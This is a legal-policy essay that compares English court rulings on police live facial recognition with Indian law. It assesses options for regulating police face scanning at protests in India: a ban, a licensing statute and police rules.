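Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, held that these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges relied on the rules' combined effect. At a crime hotspot, for instance, police may add local suspects to the watchlist only for types of offence identified as a problem there. They may add people wanted by a court to any watchlist, wherever those people live, but an officer must still find the whole operation proportionate.

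The force also had figures on false alerts to show the court. From January to early September 2024, its cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year was false; the force had raised its match threshold in July. From January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts. Britain's equality regulator calculated that 130 operations had scanned about 1.7 million faces and found, on average, 0.06% of the people on each watchlist. With an average watchlist of 15,537 names, that is about nine people per operation, or one for roughly every 1,400 faces scanned. Delhi Police have not said how many faces they scanned at Jantar Mantar, so the same calculation is not possible there.

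### How much the London policy restricts

The claimants argued that the police could still put cameras in almost any busy part of London. The policy counts a small area as a hotspot if it is in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for growth in crime. If those two quarters did not overlap, half the district would qualify. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated for the claimants that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London. He later put the figure at 62%, counting only roads and paths. The police put the usable parts of hotspots at 7.6% of London. The two sides measured different things, because the police figure appears to be a share of all London's land, including rivers and private gardens.

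The judges refused to admit Utley's evidence. They held that the share of the city a policy covers does not in itself determine whether the policy is lawful, since a clear rule can cover a large area. Whether it covers too much is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had chosen not to argue. Page (2026) therefore finds, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, that their narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Indian petitioners would do better to argue both lawfulness and proportionality, as Rahim does.

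The court also declined to consider permanent cameras because it regarded their future use as speculative. Two months later, the force announced fixed cameras for the West End by the end of 2026. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people had passed such cameras in a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, and police had made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people.

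In April 2026, Thompson was seeking to appeal, and Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal. It is unclear whether a court has given him permission.

### What carries over to India

English rulings do not bind Indian courts, but Indian judges often consider foreign cases on rights. They could easily consider who may go on a list and where the police may scan as part of the Indian requirement of a fair procedure. Delhi's 2022 order would probably fail on both questions. "Suspected individuals" does not specify what the police must suspect them of, and nothing published limits where the cameras can go.

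The English rulings are less useful to India on the question of where the police get the power to scan faces. English police have a common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, and the court that first heard Bridges' case held that this duty was a sufficient legal basis. In the 2026 case, Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police had the power, so the judges did not have to decide whether a statute was necessary. Indian police get their powers from statutes, and Article 21 requires a "procedure established by law". If Delhi Police copied the London policy, they would have a much better procedure but still no clear law authorising it.

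Indian police could argue that the general duty to prevent crime in India's criminal procedure code gives them the same authority that English police have under the common law. This argument has some force for cameras but none for the fingerprint checks alleged at Jantar Mantar, because even in England the police need a specific statutory power to take fingerprints.

The 2020 English ruling on South Wales Police also relied heavily on data protection law. That law required the impact assessment that the force got wrong, and the Information Commissioner, the independent data protection regulator, took part in the case. India's DPDP Act exempts police investigations from its assessment duty, and the regulator it creates has no members.

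The English equality duty has no close Indian equivalent. Under that duty, S.Q. Masood could have succeeded by showing that the police never checked Telangana's app for bias, without needing its error rates. An Indian legislature could adopt the duty in a single section, and it would probably help petitioners more than a longer list of principles.

English law is weaker on the match threshold. The court that first heard Bridges' case thought the rules did not need to specify the software's sensitivity settings. A force with an otherwise good policy could therefore lower the threshold and produce many more false matches without breaking its own rules.

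### The Indian proposals

In December 2022 a member of the upper house asked why India had no regulations or guidelines for facial recognition. The government cited its draft data protection bill in its reply, published in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). That bill led to the DPDP Act, whose police exemption leaves the question without an adequate answer.

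NITI Aayog's 2022 discussion paper on facial recognition had already listed biased training, a lack of transparency about algorithms, weak privacy protection and no way for people to complain as problems (cited in Rahim, 2026). The list is sound, but the paper has no legal force, so police do not need anyone's approval under it and face no penalty for ignoring it.

The most developed proposal is a private member's bill, meaning one that an individual member introduces without the government's backing. Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member from Maharashtra, introduced it on 8 December 2023, according to the Rajya Sabha's *The Facial Recognition Technology (Regulation of Police Powers) Bill, 2023* (2023). Such bills rarely pass. Bar and Bench's *Why India must pass the pending Facial Recognition Technology Bill*, a column by the law teacher Sarvesh Kumar Shahi, sets out its main provisions:

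- **Authorisation.** Police would need a magistrate's approval before using facial recognition, except in national security cases.
- **Hearing.** People would have a right to be heard before the police use it.
- **Discrimination.** Police could not use it to discriminate by caste, religion, gender or political ideology, with an exception for threats to India's security, unity and integrity.
- **Storage.** The NCRB would collect, store and share the data for up to 75 years, and the bill provides for deletion after an acquittal or discharge.
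- **Relation to the 2022 law.** Facial recognition would be legally distinct from the "measurements" that police take under the identification law.

A magistrate would be a more independent check than the police officer who approves operations in London. The security exception weakens this check, because the police would decide whether a protest threatened national unity, and no magistrate would review that decision first. The exception to the ban on discrimination is worse, because it seems to let the police target people by religion or politics in the cases where they are most tempted to.

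The right to be heard would be difficult to apply, because a court cannot hear 30,000 people before a march, and warning a fugitive of a face search would defeat its purpose. It would be more practical for the court to appoint a lawyer to argue the public's side.

The storage rule would give the NCRB much of the national face database it tried to buy in 2019, with the same 75-year limit as the 2022 law. The last provision could help people who challenge the police, because the government could no longer cite the 2022 law's power to match "measurements" as authority for face searches.

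Bar and Bench's report on the bill mentions no duty to publish, no outside auditor and no penalty for an unauthorised search, and it cites criticism that the bill is unclear about oversight and enforcement. Without such safeguards, a person the police searched for without approval might never find out. No government bill on police facial recognition appears to have followed by December 2026.

### A ban at protests

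Rahim wants the police to stop using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law. The best evidence for a ban is that some people stay away from assemblies where the police use it. Carlo told the English court she had planned to join a demonstration at the King's coronation but decided not to after the police announced they would use facial recognition there. She is a professional campaigner against the technology, so she may be unusually sensitive to it. A student who fears for a scholarship or a government job may have more reason than she did to stay at home.

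A ban also has support in European law. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), according to Bar & Bench, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man who had protested peacefully and whom the authorities in Moscow had tracked with live face scanning. The London policy allows the technology but requires officers to consider whether the cameras would deter people from a lawful assembly.

The word "peaceful" is the problem, because the police would hardly apply it to the march of 20 July. If the ban ends when an assembly stops being peaceful, the police will decide when it ends, and one violent group could expose everyone else to scanning. A better ban would apply to people instead of events, and would allow searches only for people recorded committing an offence. It would have to cover recorded video as well as live cameras.

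### A licensing statute

A statute could require outside permission for each use and set the conditions in advance. It is the only option that plainly fills the gap LiveLaw finds in Indian law on face matching at assemblies. One model is the European Union's AI Act, which bans live face scanning by police in public except to find victims of trafficking or abduction, prevent an imminent terrorist threat or locate a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, the police need outside approval, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and an entry in an EU-wide database. India's Parliament could impose similar rules on state police through its power over criminal procedure, which it shares with the states.

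The main risk of legislating is that Parliament would authorise more than it restricted. The 2022 identification law and the DPDP Act both gave the police wide latitude, and even a bill meant to regulate the police included 75-year storage and a security exception. A broad statute could leave protesters worse off, because they could no longer argue that the police lacked legal authority, and courts would presume the law constitutional.

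That risk calls for careful drafting, but it does not justify having no statute. The police already scan crowds without one, and the argument on legality has yet to stop them. At a minimum, the law would need a limited list of purposes, a short retention period, published error rates and a penalty for unauthorised searches. Approval should cover each camera operation or category of search, because magistrates could not seriously review every search when an officer in Telangana can run one in 15 seconds.

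### Police rules

Police can write detailed rules faster than a legislature can, and revise them when the software changes. The Metropolitan Police published a policy six months after deciding on a review, and a court later upheld it. Delhi Police could do the same by mid-2027, starting by publishing their match threshold, retention periods and error rates.

However, a police force can easily loosen rules it wrote itself, as Hyderabad's police seem to be doing with the rule that limits them to suspects' faces. London's rules are also backed by a data protection law and a regulator, and India lacks that backing. Even so, the British government has promised a dedicated legal framework, according to the director of the rights group Liberty, quoted in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026).

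Police rules would be more useful in India as a temporary measure under court supervision. The Supreme Court could give Delhi Police three months to file a policy covering whom they may look for, where they may use facial recognition, when they must delete data and what they must publish. It could forbid live scanning at protests until it had approved the policy. If the approval lapsed after two years, the government would have a reason to bring a bill to Parliament before then.
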